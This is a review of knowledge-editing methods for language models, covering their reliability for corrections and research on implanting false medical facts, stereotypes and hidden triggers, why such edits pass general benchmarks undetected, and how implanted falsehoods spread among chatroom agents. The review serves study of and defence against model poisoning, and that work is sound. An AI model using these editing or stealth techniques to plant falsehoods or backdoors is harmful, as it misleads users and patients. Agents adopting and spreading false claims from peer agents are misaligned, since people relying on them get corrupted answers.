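| MEMIT | One matrix in each of several MLP layers | The weights, a list of fact triples, and C₀ for each layer | Smaller changes spread over those layers |
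| AlphaEdit | The same matrices as MEMIT | The same, plus the projection matrix P and the keys of earlier edits | Changes in directions that the sampled keys hardly use |
| MEND | Matrices in layers the editor selects | The weights, example edits, and an editing network trained for that model | Low-rank changes in those layers |
| SERAC | Nothing in the original model | A trained scope classifier and counterfactual model | A readable list of edits outside the model |
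| GRACE | The output of one layer, for inputs near a stored key | Access to the model's internal vectors | A table of keys, values and radii |
| WISE | A side copy of part of an MLP layer | The weights and a routing rule | The original weights plus the edited copy |
| In-context editing | The prompt | Control over the text that reaches the model | Nothing once the text is gone |

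## How well editing corrects errors

Published success rates for editing are often above 95%, but they fall by more than half when researchers question the edited model the way an ordinary user would. Editing fixes many individual answers but is much worse at updating whatever follows from the corrected fact. Most methods tested before 2025 ruined a model within about a thousand edits. Newer methods tolerate far more edits, though retrieval still beat editing in large comparisons from 2025 and 2026.

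### Tests that start from real errors

Testing whether editing corrects errors requires questions that the model gets wrong, and the common test sets don't guarantee this. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on three of these sets before making any edits, and it already scored 47% on one, 37% on zsRE and 61% on the third. After ROME edits, it scored 96–97% on all three. Huang and colleagues argue that such scores can't show how well editing corrects errors.

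The questions the model already answered correctly before editing explain less of the final score than they seem to. A model that goes from 47.4% to 97.4% still gets only 2.6% of answers wrong, so editing must have fixed about 95% of the original errors by the test's own marking. If success turns out to be much lower elsewhere, the marking is a more likely explanation than the questions the model already knew.

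To build their test, HalluEditBench, Huang and colleagues took 143,557 triples on 26 topics from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed every triple that would make a question with more than one right answer, such as which country has diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the rest into questions, put them to three models, and found between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers per model. The test uses about 2,000 of these per model, so accuracy before editing is 0%.

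FT-M, a fine-tuning method that trains one MLP layer on the new answer, had scored 100% or nearly 100% on the older sets. Here it corrected only around 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and MEMIT's score dropped by a similar amount. The methods generally ranked in this order, from worst to best: FT-L (an older, more constrained form of fine-tuning), FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing, and GRACE. The top two, in-context editing and GRACE, don't change the model's original weights.

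A method's high efficacy score was a poor guide to its results on the other measures. Huang and colleagues tested generalization with reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions, and only in-context editing brought more than a slight improvement. GRACE, which had the highest efficacy, did worse than the unedited model on all four. They tested locality by asking about other attributes of the edited subject, such as OpenAI's CEO after an edit to its chief scientist. This test is hard for ROME and MEMIT because their key comes from the subject's name alone. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, every method except FT-M and in-context editing scored below 40% on locality.

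Huang and colleagues told edited models that their corrected answers were wrong, for up to ten turns in a row. Models often abandoned new facts supplied through in-context editing or GRACE's memory, whereas ROME and MEMIT edits remained stable on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Testing edits under realistic conditions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how edits are scored. They built a test set called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering collections, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Each edit started from the original weights, so no edit could interfere with another. Across six methods and three models, average efficacy was 95.6% on the usual editing test and 38.9% on a realistic test of the same edits. Efficacy also fell on the older sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7%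 on CounterFact, so the new questions explain only a small part of the drop.

The largest distortions come from teacher forcing, a practice borrowed from training. Suppose the question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. If the model starts with "Walter", the tester replaces this with "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". The test can therefore give partial credit for an answer the model would never have given. The test also ends once the output is as long as the right answer, so it misses any errors the model would make after that point.

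Yang and colleagues isolated four differences between the two kinds of test, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. In this table of their results, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The figures are efficacy in per cent.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual editing test) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
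| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

GRACE loses more than half of its score when instructions precede the question, probably because the instructions push the layer's input outside the radius of the stored key. This would also explain why GRACE came first on HalluEditBench, which tested efficacy with the same questions used for the edit.

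ROME's largest drop is in the last row. When allowed to keep writing, edited models repeated themselves or added irrelevant or wrong information. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The first model gave the right answer but didn't stop, which a developer might be able to fix separately, so the last row may slightly understate how well the edits worked. Even so, more than a fifth of ROME's answers were already wrong before this step.

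The newer methods do better, but their reported scores have the same flaw. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three of them on 1,000 zsRE questions with Llama-3-8B. Without teacher forcing, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 96.2% to 78.0%. RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the updates as MEND does, fell from 93.6% to 72.5%, and UltraEdit, a fast method for long runs of edits, fell from 89.9% to 58.5%. The unedited model's score also fell, from 45.7% to 18.1%, so some of the 37–61% that Llama2-7B scored before editing may also have been partial credit.

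An edited model can also give the new answer to prompts it doesn't fit. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then negated the test prompts. For example, after changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English, they had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On a version of CounterFact, a Llama-3-8B model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. They take this as evidence that editing links the subject to the new answer, mostly regardless of the words in between.

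The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. On another set, drawn from Wikidata, MEMIT's figure for negated prompts was only 6.2%. Unedited models may also handle unfinished negations badly, so some of the effect may not come from editing. Liu and colleagues also asked edited Qwen2.5-7B models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact, the model edited with MEMIT called it true only 37.3% of the time, although it gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original prompts. A correction is clearly incomplete if the edited model labels it false, though how far the model believes the new fact is a separate question.

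### When other facts depend on the corrected one

HalluEditBench includes an edit that changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki. The answer to "Where was the chief scientist of OpenAI born?" should then change from Russia to Poland. To get there, the model has to connect two facts:

1. OpenAI's chief scientist is Jakub Pachocki (the edited fact).
2. Jakub Pachocki was born in Poland (a fact the edit did not touch).

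A model can have learned both facts and still answer "Russia". It may have memorised the answer to the whole question, in which case it never looks up the chief scientist's name. Huang and colleagues found signs of this. Before editing, models got some of these longer questions right even though they got the underlying fact wrong. Pachocki's name may also become available only in a late layer, after the middle layers that would normally recall his birthplace have run. Writing out the intermediate step would help, because the name would then be part of the text.

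Two test sets, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, made such questions standard in the field. RippleEdits tests how an edit affects related facts, and MQuAKE contains questions that chain two or more facts together. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines material from both to study harmful edits. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8B gave the new answer 99.1% of the time but scored only 58.4% on portability and 41.7% on locality. Qwen2.5-7B's results were within three points of these.

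Portability had been 22.1% before the edits, so ROME improved it considerably in this test. Huang and colleagues found instead that most methods made models worse at questions of two to six steps, and that only in-context editing helped, by a small amount. The difference may depend on whether the edit adds a false fact or a true one. An unedited model is unlikely to give the consequences of a false fact, so its score starts low and can rise. It may already give some consequences of a true fact correctly, and an edit can disrupt those answers. The results of Huang and colleagues are therefore more relevant for judging corrections.

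Long chains also make the answer key harder to trust. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write their questions and gave it a six-step example to imitate. That example lists MacKenzie Scott as the spouse of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, although they had divorced in 2019.

Later work has not solved the problem. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports that after a long run of edits on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit reached 69.5% efficacy but only 8.6% portability. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, its efficacy was 46%. An edit could make the right word come next, but the model often returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the two. This is a serious limitation because an edit aimed at the next word must still hold after pages of reasoning. It could do real harm in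 medicine, where Chen, Luo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Memorization* that a model must generalize from new facts to support clinical decisions.

### Damage from many edits

Early on, even one ROME edit could wreck a model, partly because the code didn't use the same version of the subject's key, $k^*$, throughout the formula. The formula divides by $(C^{-1}k^*)^Tk^*$, which is always positive if both copies of $k^*$ are the same. If they differ, it can come close to zero, and the change to the weights then becomes enormous. A repaired version, R-ROME, uses the same key throughout.

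Long runs of edits still failed after the repair. Yang and colleagues used R-ROME for all their ROME results, and after 1,000 single edits, each of the three models answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. The average over all methods was about 9%, and most of that came from FT-M, which scored 40.5%. When they used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in groups of 20, the first group did well at first but got worse as they added later groups. In a separate test of batch sizes on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% at any batch size.

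*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing* offers a geometric explanation. A layer's output vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Over n sample texts, the typical size of the signal in direction k is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_k$ is a singular value, a measure of how much the outputs spread in that direction. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in the same direction, its relative size is

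$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 4,900 and the smallest is about 0.00004, so a shift that is negligible in one direction can be much larger than the signal in another. If successive edits push in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

This fits the older methods better than the newer ones. Larger values of $R_k$ were associated with lower efficacy for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the correlation for AlphaEdit was only −0.20 and not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence, since distortion and damage could both grow with the number of edits without one causing the other. The weakest directions may also carry little that the model needs, and the theory doesn't assume otherwise. Whatever the cause, the reasoning model's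 accuracy in mathematics dropped nearly to zero after 100 edits with ROME, while AlphaEdit left it almost unchanged.

The most effective repair so far is lifelong normalization, which UltraEdit and RLEdit both use. For each edit, the method records the layer's input and the gradient at its output, joins them into one vector z, and rescales every entry using the average m and standard deviation σ of all the edits so far:

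$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

The method then computes the weight change from the rescaled vectors, so a fact with unusually large gradients can't dominate. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that early edits help later ones, because m and σ become more accurate as edits accumulate. Under assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift, they prove that the weight changes stay limited in size and that unrelated edits interfere less and less. Their method, StableEdit, starts with a few warm-up edits and corrects for correlations between gradient entries.

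This table gives efficacy in per cent for Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits in groups of 100, on three test sets.

| Method | zsRE | FEVER | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 88.9 |

AlphaEdit's results show that a single test set can be very misleading. StableEdit also remained effective over many more edits, with 72.4% efficacy and 66.9% generalization after 500,000 edits from a set of Wikidata updates. It took 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit. Models edited with StableEdit stayed close to their original scores on five language-understanding tasks for up to 30,000 edits.

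Editing methods can now make a very large number of edits without destroying the model, but it is much less clear how many of these corrections would show up in ordinary use. UltraEdit's efficacy fell by about a third when Gu and colleagues stopped supplying the right answer during the test, and nobody has run that check at the largest scale. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports up to two million edits, but uses a judge model to mark answers only on zsRE because of the cost. Portability also remains weak. After about 20,000 StableEdit edits, Mistral-7B answered 37.2% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 29.9% when normalization was removed. The lower score is probably close to the unedited model's, since the other scores in the test without normalization were almost identical to those of the unedited model.

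Other new methods handle fewer edits. RoSE, from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), did better than AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE over short runs of edits, but its overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Editing, retrieval, fine-tuning or a new model

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing* compares weight editing with SCR, a simple retrieval method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. SCR outperformed every weight-editing method. On the reasoning model, after a series of zsRE edits, it reached 90% efficacy and 45.3% portability, compared with 46% and 7.6% for AlphaEdit. It also left locality unchanged. However, SCR slows the response to every query, because the system has to search its store and the model has to read a longer prompt. A weight edit takes longer to make but doesn't slow responses.

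*WikiBigEdit* (2025) reaches a similar result with a large stream of real Wikidata updates. Retrieval did far better than ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE, and even plain LoRA fine-tuning beat them without slowing the model down. UltraEdit and StableEdit came later, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would beat them too. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieve relevant facts from a store and then lower the probability of the model's original answer as the model writes. They report better results than existing methods for long runs of edits on three test sets.

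The best way to correct an error depends on the error. Suppose a chatbot starts describing an innocent person as a convicted criminal. Training a new model would take far too long, and fine-tuning on one example tends to correct the answer for only one wording of the question. The operator can add a correction to the system prompt or retrieval store within minutes and test it immediately. The main risk is that a persistent user gets the model to contradict the correction. A weight edit takes seconds, but ROME's single edits to Llama-3-8B failed on 31% of questions in the full QAEdit set and 44% in the smaller controlled sample. An edit makes more sense for a model that runs offline, where no one can supply the correction with each question. Even then, the maintainer would need to test reworded questions and other facts about the same person before relying on the edit.

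Retrieval is the best-supported choice for correcting a thousand outdated facts, and a fact in the store is easy to replace when it changes again. If the extra response time is unacceptable, the realistic options are LoRA fine-tuning and an editing method with lifelong normalization. A maintainer who chooses editing should keep the list of edits, because later fine-tuning can weaken them. A new model trained on recent text would correct many of the thousand facts at once, along with the facts that depend on them, which editing is worst at updating. But the new model would have its own cutoff date, so even a developer that frequently releases models needs retrieval for the latest changes.

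Editing is least suited to contested topics, because an edit installs a single answer and doesn't teach the model to explain the disagreement. Retrieval can supply sources from several sides, although the answer then depends on which sources the operator includes. Fine-tuning or training a new model can teach a general way of handling disputes. Editing benchmarks offer little guidance on contested topics. Huang and colleagues removed every question with more than one recorded answer from HalluEditBench, which was sensible for measuring corrections but excluded most of the disagreement that makes a topic contested.

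None of these studies reports a developer using weight editing to correct a product that people use. They simulate deployment, mostly on open-weight models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, and several present continuous updating as a future application. A company could be editing weights without saying so publicly. But a company that hosts its own model can change the prompt or the retrieval store at any time, and on current evidence it would have little reason to edit the weights first.

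## Experiments that implant false facts

An edit that implants a falsehood can meet a lower standard than one that corrects an error. One wrong answer to a common question may be enough, and it hardly matters if the model's other answers don't reflect the implications of the false claim. Since 2023, researchers have made small open-weight models repeat false claims about vaccines, drugs and athletes, often with success rates well above 50%. The edits barely changed the models' scores on general tests, but weight edits often changed other answers that should have stayed the same.

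### Common rumours and specialised falsehoods

Chen and colleagues compared three editing methods on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods were ROME, single-layer fine-tuning, and in-context editing without worked examples. The researchers tested 100 commonsense falsehoods, such as "boiled garlic water cures COVID-19", and 100 specialised ones, such as "osteoblasts impede myelination". They told the models to answer in a word or a short phrase, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the falsehood.

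On Llama3-8b, ROME reached 90% efficacy, 70% generalization and 72% portability for the commonsense falsehoods, compared with 52%, 47% and 29% for the specialised ones. Before editing, the model gave the false answer to only 1–2% of the direct questions. Results on the other models varied a lot. This table shows the lowest and highest scores across the five models, in per cent.

| Method | Falsehoods | Efficacy | Generalization | Portability |
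|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Commonsense | 45–90 | 32–70 | 23–72 |
| ROME | Specialised | 52–83 | 38–61 | 6–29 |
| Fine-tuning | Commonsense | 29–88 | 15–72 | 22–86 |
| Fine-tuning | Specialised | 16–68 | 7–62 | 9–62 |
| In-context editing | Commonsense | 76–99 | 65–86 | 66–94 |
| In-context editing | Specialised | 60–100 | 61–100 | 33–78 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to implant. That is clearly true of portability, which was higher for commonsense falsehoods in all 15 combinations of method and model. But efficacy was higher in only nine of the 15. Each score was based on 100 questions, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

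The wording of the questions may explain part of the portability gap. The vaccine question uses a near-synonym ("immunizations"), but the tachyon question asks about "hypothetical particles", which include many things besides tachyons, and the cytoplasm question asks about "cell gel". A model may have learned the edited fact even if it doesn't connect these phrases with it.

Other questions make the edits look more successful than they were. One asks what fluoridated tap water is "claimed to be", so a well-informed model could answer "government mind control" without endorsing the claim. The reworded vaccine question also asks what vaccines are "claimed" to contain. This kind of wording may be why the unedited Llama3-8b gave the false answer to 10% of the reworded commonsense questions but only 1% of the direct ones.

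Many of the specialised falsehoods had no true answer to replace. When asked what goblet cells inhibit, the unedited Llama3-8b answered "Mucus", which is what they secrete. Getting a model to complete a sentence like this is a weaker result than replacing a correct answer it already gives. The vaccine edit replaced a sensible answer. The edited model replied "Microchips, RFID, and tracking devices", which included two details that were not in the edit.

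The short answers also make the methods look better than they are. Yang and colleagues found that ROME did much worse when the model could write until it stopped by itself. Chen and colleagues did not test longer answers, in which their models could have qualified, contradicted or garbled the falsehood.

### One biased sentence

Chen and colleagues also implanted stereotypes, such as "secretaries are women". To test this one, they told the model that a woman and a man were late for a board meeting and asked for the secretary's gender. The correct answer is that the secretary's gender can't be determined. Editing Llama3-8b with ROME raised the share of answers that matched the implanted stereotype from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. These figures are based on only 25 statements about gender and 27 about race.

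Chen and colleagues then checked whether implanting a single biased sentence affected answers to unrelated questions. They picked five sentences at random for each of five topics (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability), and after each edit they asked the model questions from BBQ, a standard test of bias. When ROME implanted a sentence about gender in Llama3-8b, the model gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. For example, one question described an African American person and a Roma person who were shopping when the police arrived, and asked for the race of the clothing thief. The model answered "Unknown" before the secretary edit and "Black" after it.

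Fine-tuning also raised bias across topics, while in-context editing had much less effect. The size of the increase depended heavily on the implanted sentence. When fine-tuning implanted the five gender sentences, racial bias scores had a standard deviation of almost 22 points.

Chen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic for fairness, but the edits may have made the model more willing to guess rather than more prejudiced. BBQ scoring counts any definite answer to these questions as biased, and every edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer. The secretary edit also led the model to name the husband as the abuser in a couple when the question didn't indicate who was, and that guess has little to do with secretaries being women. A model that guesses who the thief is would still do harm. To separate the two explanations, one could implant a definite answer that involves no stereotype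 and see whether measured bias still rises, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

Researchers have also used editing to insert hidden triggers and weaken safety training, according to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025).

### False medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, tested 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. One example is that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it can actually cause it. They used four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a version of Llama-2 trained further on medical text.

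Each edit was a rank-one change, as in ROME, to a single matrix. In GPT-J, this matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so it contains 67 million of the model's 6.05 billion weights, or about 1.1%. The change can be specified with only 20,480 numbers because it is the product of two vectors.

*Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives exact figures for GPT-J on a slightly different set of 1,038 facts. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 2.4% of prompts before editing and 99.7% afterwards. For reworded prompts, the figure rose from 3.9% to 95.0%. CounterFact uses the same lenient criterion of comparing the two probabilities.

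The false facts also appeared in longer text, though not always coherently. After an edit that presented the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a treatment for low blood pressure, GPT-J wrote that it worked for that condition, but then mentioned its "hypotensive effects" (lowering blood pressure). After an edit that made mosquito bites the cause of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which ticks spread, the model began describing floods in Colorado. Doctors might be more likely than patients to notice that something was wrong, but Han and colleagues did not test this, and none of the studies in this section measured an effect on human readers.

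In the 2024 study, Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama-3 8B. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of questions. Some of the original answers were probably wrong, so the share of wrong answers probably rose by less than 36 percentage points. Almost two thirds of the answers stayed the same, even though the false statements targeted the content of the questions.

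To see whether other abilities survived, Han and colleagues asked questions that the edit should not affect, and their method scored better on these than fine-tuning did. They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the i-th of N tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

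and lower is better. In the 2023 version, GPT-J's perplexity was 7.82 both before and after the attack. This rules out general damage, but perplexity is almost blind to changes in particular facts. Suppose an edit makes one correct word in a text of 100,000 tokens a thousand times less likely. The perplexity would rise from 7.82 to about 7.8205, which still rounds to 7.82.

The quality of the test items is also a little uncertain. A language model wrote them, and a doctor with 12 years of experience inspected 50, finding 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. Both versions of the study report the same numbers, although GPT-3.5 wrote the items for the first and GPT-4o wrote them for the second. So the doctor may have checked only the older set.

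### EditRisk-Bench and questions with several steps

EditRisk-Bench, published by Mao and colleagues in May 2026, covers three categories of risk: misinformation, bias, and safety violations (edits that lead a model to give harmful or unethical answers). Misinformation accounts for 5,936 of its 6,863 items, but 1,868 of these describe real changes in the world, so they would be corrections if applied to an outdated model. The detailed results also concern misinformation, and the tables give only general benchmark scores for the other two categories.

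Mao and colleagues edited the weights of five open-weight models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. ROME raised efficacy on Llama3-8B-Instruct from 22% before editing to the 99% mentioned earlier. The 22% is surprisingly high, since Chen and colleagues found 1–2% on almost the same model. The scoring may give partial credit for words that the true and false answers share. The table shows the results for this model in per cent, with the last column taken from a separate set of multi-step questions. Knowledge Neurons is an older method that alters individual neurons.

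| Method | Target answer, before → after | Portability after | Locality | Final answer to multi-step questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 22.0 → 21.1 | 21.4 | 95.8 | 15.9 → 16.8 |
| ROME | 22.0 → 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 22.0 → 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.0 → 16.1 |
| IKE | 22.0 → 60.3 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 13.8 → 30.1 |
| WISE | 22.0 → 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 13.3 → 47.9 |

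After ROME edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct recalled the individual edited facts 100% of the time, but it gave the answer that follows from them on only 21.0% of multi-step questions, up from 15.6%. The 21.0% figure is generous because each question comes in several wordings and one right answer is enough to pass. Falsehoods implanted with ROME or MEMIT thus rarely carried over into the model's conclusions. This limits the harm, and contradictions between the implanted facts and those conclusions might help an attentive user notice the edit.

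ROME did better on edits reflecting real changes in the world, scoring 45.6% on multi-step questions. Mao and colleagues suggest that plausible updates are easier to implant than arbitrary falsehoods. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because 76% of the questions about real changes had only two steps, compared with 38% of those about false facts.

Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only by supplying the false facts when they asked the question. The best method, PokeMQA, got GPT-4 to the target answer on 69.5% of multi-step questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 70.1%. With all 3,000 edits in use at once, both fell to about 46%. GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign that better reasoning can make a model more vulnerable. But an operator who supplies a correction this way also wants the model to use it, so the same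 score could count as a success. These tests don't show whether larger models resist weight edits. Chen and colleagues and Han and colleagues worked only with models below 10 billion parameters, and both name this as a limitation.

### Testing the claim of stealth

All three groups argue that implanted falsehoods are hard to notice because the model otherwise performs as before. Chen and colleagues tested Llama3-8b on yes-no questions (BoolQ), factual questions (NaturalQuestions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and whether one sentence follows from another (NLI). After ROME implanted a falsehood, the average score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, and scores on the other two tests changed by less than 0.1 points. Corrections made with ROME had similarly small effects, so these scores could not be used to distinguish malicious edits from corrections.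 Mao and colleagues found no drop larger than 1.3 points when they used ROME to implant misinformation in the same model.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Both papers report that the unedited model scored 99.6% on GSM8K, and Mao and colleagues report 92.3% for the older Llama2-7B. Those scores are implausible for small models from 2023 and 2024, especially since Chen and colleagues told theirs to answer with only a number. The most likely explanation is faulty grading, and grading that passes nearly every answer cannot show whether editing damaged the model. Mao and colleagues' scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct after bias edits also match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, for all three methods and all four tests, even though the two papers' scores for the unedited model differ. The matching scores should therefore not count as an independent replication.

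ROME's locality score of 41.7% means that more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. The measure itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since Knowledge Neurons, which changed hardly any target answers, scored 95.8% on it. An edited model can have low locality and still score well on general tests because they contain very few questions closely related to the edited fact. If an edit changes half of a model's answers about one person, and a test of 1,000 questions has two about that person, the score will typically move by 0.1 points.

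Chen and colleagues describe their edits as highly stealthy on the basis of four general tests, but in their bias experiment, one biased sentence could clearly change the results of a fairness test. A buyer who ran BBQ on the original and the edited model might well have noticed that edit. An edit's stealth therefore depends on which questions the tester chooses, and a tester who doesn't know which fact to suspect has little chance of choosing the right ones.

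WISE scored 100% on locality, which makes its edits harder to notice in the model's answers, but its side memory is visible in the downloaded files. Its success rate is also doubtful, given its poor result in the realistic test by Yang and colleagues. ROME leaves no extra component, but it disturbs more of the model's other answers.

An implanted false fact is therefore hard to notice for someone who downloads a model and checks only its general scores. Such checks would be little protection against a model like PoisonGPT, an edited GPT-J that a security company published as a demonstration in 2023. Someone who has the original model for comparison and asks about the right subject can detect the edit. Methods that examine the model's internals or output probabilities can also help, although Mao and colleagues found that their detector did not work well on unfamiliar editing methods.

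### Falsehoods that spread between agents

An edited model can also pass a falsehood on to other models. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) put five agents in a shared chatroom and had them discuss one fact for three rounds. All five ran on the same model, but the researchers had trained one agent's copy to support its answers with more evidence and then edited it with ROME. They counted how often each agent gave the false answer. The table shows the results, in per cent, for 1,000 CounterFact statements.

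| Model | Edited agent alone | Edited agent after the chat | Unedited agents after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 80.6 | 79.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 93.4 | 61.7 | 50.9 |

On zsRE, the unedited agents gave the false answer between 22% and 43% of the time. Toxic claims, such as a baseball player being a beggar, spread less, at about 10–18% across both data sets. Ju and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the models' safety training.

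The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. Vicuna's edited agent gave the false answer almost every time when alone, but only 62.7% of the time after talking to four unedited agents. The falsehood spread less in larger groups. With ten Vicuna agents, 28.8% of the unedited agents' answers were false, compared with 45.8% when there was only one unedited agent. All three models resisted the falsehood least when the agents spoke in random order.

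The extra training in giving evidence mattered only for Vicuna, where it raised the spread on CounterFact from 23% to 42%. It added less than four points on either data set for the other two models, which were already easy to persuade. In a separate test with no edited agent, Ju and colleagues put the false answer in the prompt, and LLaMA 3 repeated it 75.7% of the time and Gemma 96.0%. Much of the spread may therefore come from the models' readiness to accept whatever they read. Anyone able to post messages in the chatroom could exploit that readiness without editing a model. Ju and colleagues assume that the platform controls all the prompts, in which case editing the weights gives an attacker a way around that restriction.

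The false facts also persisted after the conversation ended. Some agents stored the chat transcripts and searched them when answering later questions, when the edited agent was no longer present. They gave the false answer to 27–51% of the CounterFact questions and 19–32% of the zsRE questions. But the store held only transcripts from these experiments. In real use, the store would probably also include reference documents, which could contradict the false claim.

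Ju and colleagues again used a general test, MMLU, to argue that the edits did no wider harm. Average scores changed by less than 0.1 points from start to finish. However, Gemma scored only 13.7% before editing, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on a test with four options. A score that low suggests a problem in how they ran the test, so Gemma's stable score is not evidence that the edits were harmless.

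*Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, found almost no harm in a practical task. The researchers built a programming team with a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. They edited one coder with a false fact relevant to the task, such as that the Python function for removing duplicates from a list is `distinct()` instead of `set()`. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the team's success rate was 71.5% without an edit and 71.0% with a ROME edit. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, it fell from 30.7% to 29.9%. A third model, InternLM 7B, solved only 5% of the tasks without an edit, so its success rate could not fall much.

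The teams often found a solution that avoided the disputed function, although performance collapsed when the researchers added too many false facts. The chatroom agents could not avoid the false claim because it was the topic they had to discuss. Falsehoods may therefore spread most easily in discussions without an outside check, and matter less when a team can reach its goal another way.

More recent work puts the false idea in an agent's prompt or context instead of its weights. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models how false claims pass between six agents built on newer LLMs, including GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the first agent received an idea through its system prompt and spread it to others in ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, where it persisted after their contexts were reset. It did not spread to agents given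 an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. In 2024, Ju and colleagues had similarly suggested prompting agents to check new claims against established facts, but they did not test this on their edited agents.

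## Whether an edited model believes the new fact

A model can repeat a false statement without using it anywhere else. Suppose an edit makes it answer that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). If it still sets the oven to 350°F when someone asks for a recipe, the edit has changed little beyond that one answer. To count as a belief, the new fact has to carry over to tasks such as writing recipes and estimating costs, and the model has to maintain it when users argue back. The fastest editing methods rarely achieve this. Training on thousands of documents written as if the fact were true often does, except when the falsehood is blatant.

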